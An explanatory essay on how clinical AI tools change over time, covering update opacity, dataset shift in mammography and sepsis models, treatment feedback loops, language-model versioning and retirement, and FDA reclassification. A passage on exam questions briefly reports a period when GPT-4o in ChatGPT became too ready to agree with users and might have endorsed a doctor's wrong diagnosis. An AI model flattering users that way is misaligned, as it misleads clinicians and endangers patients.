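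A heatmap doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only the current version. Hatherley suggests that developers work on explanations that compare two versions directly, but warns that these could be inaccurate or overload busy clinicians. Compatibility scores are also limited, because they require correct answers to compare with, and there is no universally accepted test for sepsis.

Hatherley expects update opacity to slow relearning and lead users to assume that the newest answer must be the best. Wang and Yin's results partly support the second concern. The more their participants thought the explanations had changed, the more accurate they thought the AI had become, even though nobody had told them whether its answers were right.

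Users may not know that an update has happened. Mohanty, Lim and Luther note in *What Lies Beneath?* (2025) that design guidelines encourage developers to tell users when a model's capabilities change. But thorough testing can become impractical once AI is part of specialised work, so developers often release updates without notice or with little explanation.

However, clinicians may not need to know why a tool's answers changed. The players in Bansal's game needed to know which boxes Marvin got wrong, not why. A doctor who learns that the new version is worse on elderly patients can act on that without understanding its calculations. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) move towards this view in *Update Opacity*, arguing that users need enough understanding to recognise an important change and respond to it, not a complete account of its causes. Suppliers can fail to provide this by not recording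 the change, burying it in technical documents, or describing it in a form that clinicians can't use during acute care. Telling users about every change would also fail, because they would miss the important ones.

The same distinction weakens Hatherley's suggestion that simpler models, whose workings people can follow, may often be the best choice for now. In Siddappa and colleagues' simulation, anyone could have read the model's weights, but working out from them which patients were about to drop off the alert list would have been much harder.

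### Don't human experts change too?

Hatherley considers the objection that worrying about update opacity is a double standard. A consultant may give different advice from one year to the next without telling anyone they have changed their mind. Committees often revise clinical guidelines, and doctors who follow the guidelines may not know why they changed.

Hatherley replies that such changes can cause trouble for people as well, citing a study which found that frequent, unexplained changes to guidance on protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic confused doctors and made them distrustful. But Hatherley thinks software deserves more concern, because a small change to a model can alter its answers drastically for no apparent reason, whereas a doctor can ask a colleague to explain a change of mind. Automation bias also makes people less likely to question the model's answers, and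 one update can affect millions of decisions.

The argument from explanation is weaker than it looks, because the reason a consultant gives may not be the real one, and a junior doctor may hesitate to ask. Hatherley also offers no measurements of how consistently human experts judge the same case over time, so the claim that they change less abruptly is plausible but untested.

Guidelines are a better comparison, because one revision can affect thousands of doctors at once. A doctor can compare the old and new versions to see which recommendations changed, even if the reasons are missing. After an update to an AI image reader, the screen may look the same, and the doctor may have no list of the cases the tool now scores differently. Doctors do often follow changes they can't explain, but that doesn't justify leaving them unaware of what has changed.

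The scale of software is also partly an advantage. A supplier can run the old and new versions of a tool on the same 100,000 mammograms and count every answer that changed, which nobody can do with a consultant who has changed their mind.

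## How can a tool's accuracy change without an update?

A tool can become less accurate without an update, because its accuracy also depends on the patients and on the images and records it receives. Changes in these, called dataset shift, may be even harder for clinicians to notice than an update, because there is no new version number and the supplier may not know that anything has changed.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, which is usually unstated. Patients, diseases, standards of care, and the ways hospitals measure and record things all change. A new X-ray machine may produce slightly different images, or a hospital may adopt new diagnosis codes that an old model doesn't recognise. Doctors may start ordering a test earlier. The tool can also change patients' care, and therefore the outcomes that people later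 use to judge it.

Some of these changes move a tool's scores up or down without changing their order. Suppose a tool gives three healthy women scores of 2, 3 and 4 and a woman with cancer a score of 8, and flags any score of 6 or more. If a new machine adds 3 to every score, the woman with cancer still ranks first, so the AUC stays the same, but the tool now also flags two of the healthy women.

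### An upgrade to the X-ray machines

Researchers ran a breast screening tool called Mia, made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 examinations from 2016 to 2019 in Grampian, north-east Scotland. They used one version of Mia throughout, and it ranked the examinations well, with an AUC of 0.95. But at the threshold Kheiron had set in advance, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled.

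Kheiron used some of the Scottish examinations to set a higher threshold. The researchers then found that Mia's recall rate had jumped at four of the five X-ray machines, and that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% with version 1.7 and between 23.8% and 38.6% with version 1.8. The first human reader's rate changed little, from 3.8–6.9% to 2.5–7.9%. The machines received the upgrade at different times, so a change in the patients probably doesn't explain the jumps.

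A flag would have become much less informative. About 8 in every 1,000 women had a cancer that radiologists found at screening. If Mia flags 110 of 1,000 women and catches 7 of the 8 cancers, about 1 flag in 16 is correct. If it flags 310 women, at most about 1 flag in 39 can be correct, even if it catches all 8. Radiologists would have had little warning, since they read the images as accurately as before.

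The remedy was a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software, 0.27 for the old and 0.43 for the new. A score of 0.35 would therefore count as suspicious with the old software but not with the new. In a test on 45,444 examinations, the two thresholds lowered Mia's recall rate to 13.0%. Compared with Kheiron's original threshold, they avoided about 16,000 recalls but missed 21 more of the 303 screen-detected cancers. The threshold for the new software was less certain, because radiologists had found few cancers since the upgrade and the researchers had to supply Kheiron with 35 extra cases.

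*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the same screening service's use of Mia on current patients in 2023. This time the service paused all changes to its X-ray machines for the seven months of the study, which would be hard to do permanently. Kheiron recommended recalibrating the tool first, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the researchers used thresholds from the earlier data.

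Mia recalled 14.6% of women, slightly more than before. De Vries and colleagues suggest that this could be due to ordinary variation or a change to the machines' software before the study began. Mia itself had also moved from version 2 to version 3, so the cause is unclear. Radiologists reviewed 1,345 examinations again because Mia had flagged them and the radiologists had not recalled them. They dismissed 96% of the flags but still found 11 extra cancers.

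An old coding error had a larger effect. It ended sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women (29%) never reached Mia. Radiologists saw Mia's opinion only when it disagreed with their decision not to recall a woman. For these women, no flag appeared because Mia had not analysed their images.

### A threshold set on old images

Google's researchers set the initial thresholds for their mammography system using examinations from 2016, then ran it at two London screening services from late 2023. After about two weeks, the system was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the system still ranked individual breasts by likelihood of cancer as well as it had on the older examinations, with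 an AUC of 0.98 on both.

The researchers wanted the system's recall rate to be no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's, so they raised the thresholds. The first readers recalled 4.7% of women at both services. With the higher thresholds, the system recalled 6.7% at the first service, which just met the target, and 10.0% at the second, which was still more than 3 points over it.

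The higher thresholds didn't make the system better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, and they may have caused it to miss some cancers it would otherwise have flagged. The study can't establish how many, because it included only 73 cancers at the two services and had no follow-up for interval cancers. The researchers used the recall rate as their guide because most outcomes were not yet known, but that rate doesn't measure whether the system recalled the right women.

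Several things had changed since 2016, including the equipment. In the older data, Google's system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Grampian, compared with 6.3% for an earlier machine from the same manufacturer. Human readers had also become more selective, especially at the second service, which widened the gap between them and the system. If the newer machines alone had raised the scores, a higher threshold for the whole service would also have removed flags on images from older machines that had been working well.

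Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) compared mammography machines directly in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. They ran one version of ProFound AI, which scores examinations from 0 to 100, on 22,673 examinations from a Swiss screening programme. They first applied the same threshold to all the examinations, then calculated the best threshold for each machine. The counts of flagged cancers include 15 interval cancers.

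| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all examinations | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Median score, screen-detected cancers | 75 | 28 | 74 |
| Examinations flagged at a threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Cancers flagged at a threshold of 23 | 67 of 74 | 23 of 35 | 19 of 21 |
| Best threshold for the machine | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Examinations flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
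| Cancers flagged at that threshold | 65 of 74 | 27 of 35 | 19 of 21 |

With separate thresholds, the tool flagged almost a third fewer examinations overall and about the same number of cancers. But it still missed 8 of the 35 cancers on Philips images, while radiologists without AI had missed 2. The tool therefore seems to be worse at recognising cancers on these images, and a new threshold can't correct that. Its developer had trained it mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues suspect this is why, though differences in image processing could also explain it. The study included few cancers, and the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same examinations, which makes the results look better than they would on new patients.

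A score of 28 was typical of a cancer on the Philips machine but well below the best threshold for the Siemens one. Radiologists in a screening programme usually read images from several machines, so they could easily misjudge such a score. The tool's licence covered all three machines, and neither the programme nor its radiologists knew at first that scores differed between them. One of the six sites changed its machine during the study. If its radiologists had been using the tool, the change would have made much of what they had learned about the tool's scores out of date.

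### One sepsis model in many hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how much patients and clinical practice can affect accuracy. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found 0.63. The model sent alerts during 18% of hospital stays, yet it identified sepsis that doctors had not treated promptly in only 7% of the patients who had it.

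Dataset shift doesn't account for all of this gap, because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considered its definition, which relied on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. When Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the model's second version on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts, its AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions they used (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

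Accuracy also varies between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the first version did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Other illnesses can look like sepsis, which may make the model less able to pick out the patients who have it. The model's accuracy might therefore fall at a hospital that opened a cancer centre. Accuracy also varies between departments. When Dutta and colleagues tested how well the second version predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, its AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A nurse who moved from an emergency department to intensive care would therefore have reason to trust the score less.

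The first version of Epic's sepsis model also depended on what doctors were already doing. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that the model's accuracy was 87% over the whole hospital stay, but 62% when researchers used only predictions from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53% for predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers thought the model's inputs partly reflected doctors' suspicions. If so, a change in when doctors order tests or drugs could change its accuracy even if the patients were the same.

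The COVID-19 pandemic changed hospitals' patients and their care within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the number of alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations and had 35% fewer patients, which would have raised the share to only about 14% if the number of alerts had stayed the same, but the number grew by 43%.

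The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The researchers didn't measure the model's accuracy, so it may have been correctly identifying sicker patients. Even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections.

### Does the criticism still apply?

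Epic has replied to several critical studies by pointing out that they tested an old model. In 2023, a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that one such study "does not reflect the performance of our updated model". The company replied similarly to a 2026 meta-analysis that found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

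A 2026 study by Wong and colleagues provides good evidence that the second version is better. They ran both versions on the same patients in four health systems. The first version had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second did better in every system. But in August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, and 95 were using the second. The older findings no longer described Epic's newest product, but they still applied to many of the hospitals using its software.

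The second version also lets each hospital adjust the model using its own past patients. Epic presents this as a response to variation between sites. All four health systems made the adjustment, but their results still varied widely, including the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Two hospitals using "version 2" therefore have different models, so good results at one are only partial evidence for the other. Dutta and colleagues tested a model trained on patients from early 2023 and found no decline in accuracy over nearly six months in 2024. This is encouraging, but the test was short, and clinicians couldn't see the scores, so it couldn't show how accuracy would change once they acted on them.

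### When acting on a warning makes it look wrong

Successful treatment can hide whether a single sepsis alert was correct, and over many patients it can make a good tool appear to get worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a septic shock model whose high scores prompt staff to give fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent the fall in blood pressure that the model predicted.

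In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients will develop shock unless someone intervenes. The model flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100, so 53% of its flags are correct and its sensitivity is 80%. Staff treat the flagged patients and prevent half of the 80 cases. The records then contain 60 cases of shock, 40 of them in flagged patients. Only 27% of flags appear correct, and sensitivity appears to be 67%, although the model's predictions have not changed.

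Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction that amounts to adding the prevented cases back:

True share of correct flags = (cases among flagged patients + cases prevented) ÷ flags.

In the example, this is (40 + 40) ÷ 150, or 53%. Nobody can count the prevented cases, so a hospital has to estimate them from how well the treatment works. The correction recovered the true figures in simulations, but a poor estimate of the treatment's effect would make it unreliable. It also works only for tools that make one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it can't be used on the Epic model.

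A tool's effect on care can also make it look more accurate than it is. Researchers often count a patient as having sepsis partly because a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders for a patient who doesn't have sepsis, the alert may be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results for the second version. They found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after that version was introduced, which suggests the effect was small. But the first version had already been sending alerts at all four sites, so alerts may have raised the recorded rate in both periods.

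The most harmful form of feedback can leave a tool's measured accuracy high. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will die even with treatment, so doctors withhold it. Some who could have survived then die, and their deaths appear to confirm the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that a model can harm patients in this way and still rank them accurately by risk. A drop in AUC, a measure of that ranking, can be a good sign after a tool is introduced, because it may mean that doctors are saving patients whom the model correctly identified as in danger.

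## How do language-model assistants change while clinicians are using them?

A language-model assistant is harder to keep track of than Transpara, which does one job and has numbered versions. A doctor may use the same general model to suggest a diagnosis, check a prescription and draft a letter, so a change that improves the model at one task can make it worse at another. The company that sells the assistant often gets the model from another company and adds instructions and search tools, which can change separately from the model.

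Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built an assistant called AI Consult to check clinicians' decisions during patient visits. It runs on a model from OpenAI. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda designed the tool so that the model would be easy to replace. Penda decides when to replace it, unless OpenAI retires the model first.

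### The same question can get different answers

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so two doctors who type the same question can get different answers from the same version of a model. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), researchers had a system review each patient's medicines ten times and used a second language model to score the results. The scores were highly consistent for only 27 of 190 patients (14%). The scoring model varied only about a fifth as much as the system did, so most of the variation came from the reviews.

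Total scores can look much steadier. *AI in respiratory care* tested six chatbots on the same questions seven days in a row and found no trend in accuracy. ChatGPT-5, for instance, got between 54 and 58 of 60 two-choice questions right each day. Those totals don't show whether it missed the same questions every time.

Doctors' ratings vary too. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), the median standard deviation of ratings in four scenarios ranged from 0.40 to 0.55 for models and from 0.77 to 1.39 for physicians. But randomness in a model makes updates harder to notice, because a doctor who gets a surprising answer can't tell from that answer alone whether the model has changed or would have answered differently on a second try.

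### What can change, and who controls it

| Part | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Writes the answer | The model company |
| Instructions | Tell the model its role, what to check and how to reply | The company or hospital that built the assistant |
| Search sources | Supply guidelines and papers for the answer | The search provider, though a hospital may be able to turn search off |
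| Safety filters | Block or stop some requests and answers | The model company, and sometimes the assistant's builder |
| Automatic choice of model | Sends each question to one of several models | Whoever runs the service |

Penda set AI Consult's threshold for red alerts through rules and examples in the model's instructions, and rewrote them when the alerts came too often. A new model may interpret the same text differently. OpenAI's *Backward compatibility* tells developers to expect this when they change versions, and classes it as a compatible change. That means only that existing software will keep running, so answers that were correct may still become wrong.

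An assistant's answers can change when its search sources do, even if the model stays the same. OpenAI sells hospitals a product called ChatGPT for Healthcare, in which administrators decide who can use clinical search. The system picks the sources for each question, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare*. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records the November 2026 release of healthcare configurations of four models for developers, which search a dedicated index of medical sources. It also describes safety monitoring for GPT-6 Astra that can stop a conversation for review during some multi-step tasks. Hospitals can test these features, but OpenAI decides when to change them.

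### Fixed versions, moving names and retirement dates

Developers who use OpenAI's models through its API must specify a model by name. A name such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 refers to a fixed version, but chat-latest refers to whichever model ChatGPT's paying users currently get. OpenAI updated chat-latest on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, so an assistant using it would have changed four times in five months without its developer doing anything. OpenAI recommends other models for products in regular use.

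Some model names don't include a date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, gives the default version of that model as gpt-6-astra. A service can also change while the model's name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both worse at understanding images, and advised developers who used images to repeat their tests. Although the fix improved the models, a hospital that had tested either one on 23 September would have had outdated results two days later.

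Fixed versions don't last long either. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. It will shut down two versions of GPT-4o, the model family that AI Consult used, on 14 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, but it announced the GPT-4o shutdown only three months ahead.

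Doctors who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT had much less time to prepare. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February but keep it available through the API. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models and sets its own dates for retiring them. *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, reports that Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o services to begin on 9 March 2026. Two hospitals using the same model through different companies could lose it ten months apart.

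A hospital that builds its own assistant can keep the instructions, its own documents and the model version the same until that version is retired, but it may not be able to keep every setting. For example, the Nairobi researchers later set GPT-4o's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, to a low 0.1, but GPT-6 Astra doesn't let developers set it. A hospital that buys ChatGPT for Healthcare has less control over the model. OpenAI's help page lists controls for access, search and connected tools, but none for staying on an older version.

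*Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* suggests that a hospital could also run an openly available model on its own computers, with its own instructions. No supplier could then change or retire the model, but medical guidance would still change. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on current Australian clinical policy, had to correct its own answer on acute rheumatic fever in October 2026 to match the current guideline. A hospital that freezes everything therefore risks outdated advice. It could turn on search to keep up, but it would then have less control over what the assistant reads.

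### Which answers changed?

*The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* (Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT's answers to the same 191 practice questions for the British medical licensing exam in June 2023 and December 2024. The researchers selected "GPT-4" from the menu both times. With five answer options, ChatGPT got 168 questions right in 2023 and 179 in 2024. Without options, its score rose from 130 to 156.

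The paper doesn't report how many individual answers changed. But its significance test for each type of question depends on how many answers changed in each direction, so one can work the numbers out from the published results. These are the counts for questions without options:

| Type of question | Questions | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 57 | 4 | 0 |
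| Investigation | 27 | 4 | 2 |
| Core medical knowledge | 32 | 7 | 3 |
| Management | 43 | 16 | 6 |
| Pharmacology | 32 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 191 | 40 | 14 |

Without answer options, ChatGPT corrected almost three answers for every new error, and 116 of the 130 answers that were right at first stayed right, a compatibility score of 89%. About half of the management answers switched between right and wrong, while diagnosis had no new errors. With answer options, the results are consistent with 16 corrections and 5 new errors, for a score of 97%. The paper gives a p-value of 1.00 for the overall change without options, which must be a mistake, since its own totals show a net gain of 26 correct answers. The researchers asked each question only once per round, so some of the switches may be due to chance.

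*Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* (Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots on the same 12 thyroid cases in April 2024 and March 2025. ChatGPT changed its answer in 4 cases, Copilot in 5 and Gemini in 7. Some changes moved towards the guidelines and others moved away, but the paper's counts of each don't add up. Five of the cases had two equally acceptable answers, so a changed answer wasn't necessarily better or worse.

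Most of these results no longer describe current models, because the companies have replaced the ones that were tested. The same is true of the best-known example, in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between two versions in 2023. Zhang (2026) cites this drop in *Same Name, Moving Target* to argue that reviews shouldn't treat "GPT-4" as a single model.

A newer model can be worse than its predecessor at a clinically useful task. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models supported their clinical claims with exact quotations. GPT-5 mini averaged 79.9 over three rounds, while the newer GPT-5.4 mini averaged 65.3. The older model's worst round (78.3) was well above the newer one's best (68.8), so the gap is too large to attribute to variation between runs.

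It is hard to predict which correct answers an update will make wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked at general questions that one version of the language model Qwen got right and the next got wrong. For example, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but the new one chose the howler monkey. The old model's uncertainty explained only some of these new errors, and the best warning sign depended on the type of task. A hospital therefore couldn't safely limit its rechecks to questions on which the old model was uncertain.

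Exam questions also miss some changes in behaviour. The Swedish benchmark paper describes a period when GPT-4o in ChatGPT became too ready to agree with its users. The model might then have supported a doctor's wrong diagnosis, even if it could have answered a neutral exam question correctly. The problem did not affect the API, so a hospital's own assistant built on the API could have behaved normally while doctors using ChatGPT encountered the problem.

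### The Nairobi clinics

AI Consult is one of the few language-model assistants that researchers have studied in everyday care. Most of its users are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised internship and see patients on their own. When an officer finishes a section of the record, the tool sends the notes to the model. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and the officer must read a red alert before continuing. The officer still makes the decision. One of them told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a baby's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

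Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in 15 clinics access to the tool from January to April 2025. For the others, it ran without showing its output. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent physicians reviewed a random sample of 5,666 without knowing who had used AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group didn't feel better, a difference that was not significant. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it.

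Penda revised the tool during the first month. After complaints, it changed the instructions and alert criteria, for example to prevent recommendations for tests that the clinics didn't offer. It also rewrote the code so that answers took under three seconds on average. At first, clinicians left almost as many red alerts unresolved as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. After Penda began coaching them and showing them how they compared with their peers, they resolved more. The tool's effect grew after the first month, but by then clinicians had a revised tool, more practice and active coaching, so the study can't separate their effects.

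The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red also fell, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes that caused alerts. This is plausible, though the new alert criteria may account for some of the fall.

A later trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, focused on the effect on patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers found that the odds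 of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

Reviewers of the records were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate in the AI group. They judged the tool's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of 1,000 red alerts, but clinicians followed it fully in only 195 and partly in 573. A more accurate model might therefore add little unless clinicians also acted on more of its advice.

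The trial used a fixed set of instructions, but exactly which model was tested is unclear. Agweyu and colleagues list it as "GPT-4o (May 2025 release)". Recruitment began on 22 April 2025, before any May release could have been available, and the GPT-4o versions on OpenAI's retirement list date from August and November 2024. The label could be a mistake, or the model could have changed during the trial. The researchers describe their results as "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". OpenAI suggests replacing GPT-4o with GPT-6 Luna, which the trial didn't test.

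### Hospital systems and personal accounts

OpenEvidence has hundreds of thousands of monthly users, so a change to a single assistant can reach many clinicians. The Harvard study's count doesn't show how many of them use it with their hospital's approval. Penda supplied its own tool, AI Consult. Clinicians had to click a button to ask the first version for advice, and they did so in about 60% of visits. The later version checked every visit automatically.

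When a model changes, a hospital that runs its own assistant can test the replacement before its staff see it. A doctor who uses an individual account, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, has to notice and judge any change alone.

### Is each new model a new tool to learn?

One view is that clinicians needn't worry much about these changes because the models keep getting better, and average results mostly support this. *Generative artificial intelligence and large language models in sports medicine*, a 2026 review, found that newer versions generally did better than older ones. In the British exam test, a doctor unaware of the updates would have received more correct answers after them.

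But a hospital may use an assistant for one narrow task, and the average is a poor guide to performance on that task. A hospital that relied on GPT-5 mini to support claims with quotations would have got worse results by moving to GPT-5.4 mini. *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's 2023 explanation that it lets developers stay on a fixed version because a new one may do worse on some tasks. Even rare new errors can do harm, since physicians in the Pakistani trial scored lower when some of ChatGPT's advice was wrong.

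Between 89% and 97% of ChatGPT's correct exam answers stayed correct over 18 months, so a new model is not necessarily a new tool. Clinicians who use assistants may also have less detailed knowledge of their tool to lose than radiologists do. A radiologist sees the same tool analyze thousands of similar images, whereas a doctor may ask an assistant about a rash and then a drug dose, and never find out whether either answer was right. Such a doctor probably brings a general level of trust to a new model, which may be too high for some tasks and too low for others.

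The amount of relearning therefore depends on the task. A hospital that uses an assistant to check prescriptions could run the old and new models on the same past cases, several times each to allow for randomness, and have a pharmacist examine the answers that changed. OpenAI similarly advises developers to compare both models on representative requests before switching. If the new errors all involved one class of drug, staff would need to learn about only those errors and could otherwise use the assistant as before.

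## What happens when a tool is reclassified?

A tool's official status can change while its software stays the same. A regulator may decide that a program no longer counts as a medical device, or move it to a different risk class. A developer or government may judge that a general-purpose AI model is too dangerous to offer without restrictions. These decisions can change what evidence the supplier has to produce, who supervises the tool, which warnings clinicians see and whether they can use it. They don't usually change the tool's accuracy, though a restriction can if it sends some questions to a different model.

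### Decision support that is not a device

American law has excluded some decision support from the definition of a medical device since December 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
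3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on the software.

The table applies the criteria to some of the guidance's examples. It assumes that a doctor can review the basis of the first two.

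| Software | Status in the US | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that two drugs interact | Not a device | It compares a prescription with known information |
| Prioritised list of arthritis treatments | Not a device | It offers options for the doctor to consider |
| Sepsis alert | Device | The doctor is unlikely to have time to review its basis |
| Software that highlights abnormalities on a scan | Device | It analyses a medical image |

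An image reader such as Transpara would therefore count as a device even if it explained its scores well. The criteria are harder to apply to a language-model assistant, which may answer one question with a list of possible diagnoses and the next with a single instruction.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data for the current patient. The criterion concerns what the developer intends and discloses, so the software doesn't become a device if a doctor accepts every recommendation without reading any of this. Access to an explanation doesn't guarantee good judgement either. In the Michigan experiment, heatmaps did little to protect the hospital clinicians from biased models.

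The supplier of a device must follow the FDA's rules on matters such as labelling and reporting serious injuries, and often needs the agency's permission to sell it. These rules don't apply to non-device software, and the supplier normally decides whether its software meets the four criteria for that category. A hospital that buys the software may be the first independent organisation to examine the evidence for it.

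### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA kept the four criteria but changed how it interprets and enforces them. In its 2022 guidance, the agency said that software fails the third criterion if it gives a specific diagnosis, treatment or risk score, because such output directs the clinician's judgement instead of supporting it. It reasoned that people are more likely to accept a single answer than one option from a list.

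The 2026 guidance makes an exception where only one option is clinically appropriate. If the software meets the other criteria, the FDA "does not intend to enforce requirements" that apply to devices. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency did not define "clinically appropriate", so suppliers have some room to decide which products qualify.

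The FDA also no longer treats urgency as a reason for software to fail the third criterion, according to Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things*. Urgent software still fails the fourth criterion, which limits the effect of this change. The current text, issued on 29 January, corrects leftover references to time-critical decisions in the 6 January version. In it, the FDA also asks developers to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading clinicians.

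Health Law Advisor notes that the FDA made these changes only a year after defending some of its stricter positions by rejecting a petition against them. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the agency did so without seeking public comment. On 7 January the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports, which left developers without one of the agency's main statements of what evidence such software needs.

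### One risk score, two legal positions

Suppose a calculator uses a patient's age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking history to estimate their risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. It estimates one patient's risk at 12% and shows the doctor its inputs, its method and its validation results.

This calculator was a device under the 2022 guidance because it gave a risk score for a specific disease. Under the 2026 policy, its supplier can argue that a single score is the only clinically appropriate output. If the FDA agrees, it won't enforce the device requirements, even though the software hasn't changed.

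The patient's estimated risk is still 12%, and the doctor has no new reason to trust it more or less. But a competitor could now launch a similar calculator without first showing the FDA any evidence. A doctor who found that calculator at a new job couldn't assume the FDA had reviewed it.

The calculator's new legal status is also less secure than a full exemption, because it is still a device and the FDA could change its policy of not actively regulating it. If the supplier adapted the calculator to warn that a patient may have a heart attack within hours, the calculator would have to meet the device requirements, because the doctor would have little time to review the warning.

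The FDA has also tightened its policy. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, the 2022 guidance removed the exemption from several types of software that had seemed to qualify under a 2019 draft. A product could have looked exempt in 2019, been classed as a device in 2022 and escaped enforcement in 2026 without any change in the answers it gave.

### Risk classes in the United States

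The FDA puts devices into three classes by their risk and the controls they need. Suppliers can sell most class I devices without prior review. For class II, they usually have to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and meet any special requirements for that type. For class III, they generally have to show that the device itself is safe and effective, often with clinical studies.

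In January 2020, the FDA moved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and similar software for some other images, from class III to class II. The change did not affect the accuracy of existing products, and radiologists still had to make the final decision. New suppliers gained an easier route to market, although they still had to show that readers performed better with the software than without it. Radiologists might therefore see more competing products with different capabilities.

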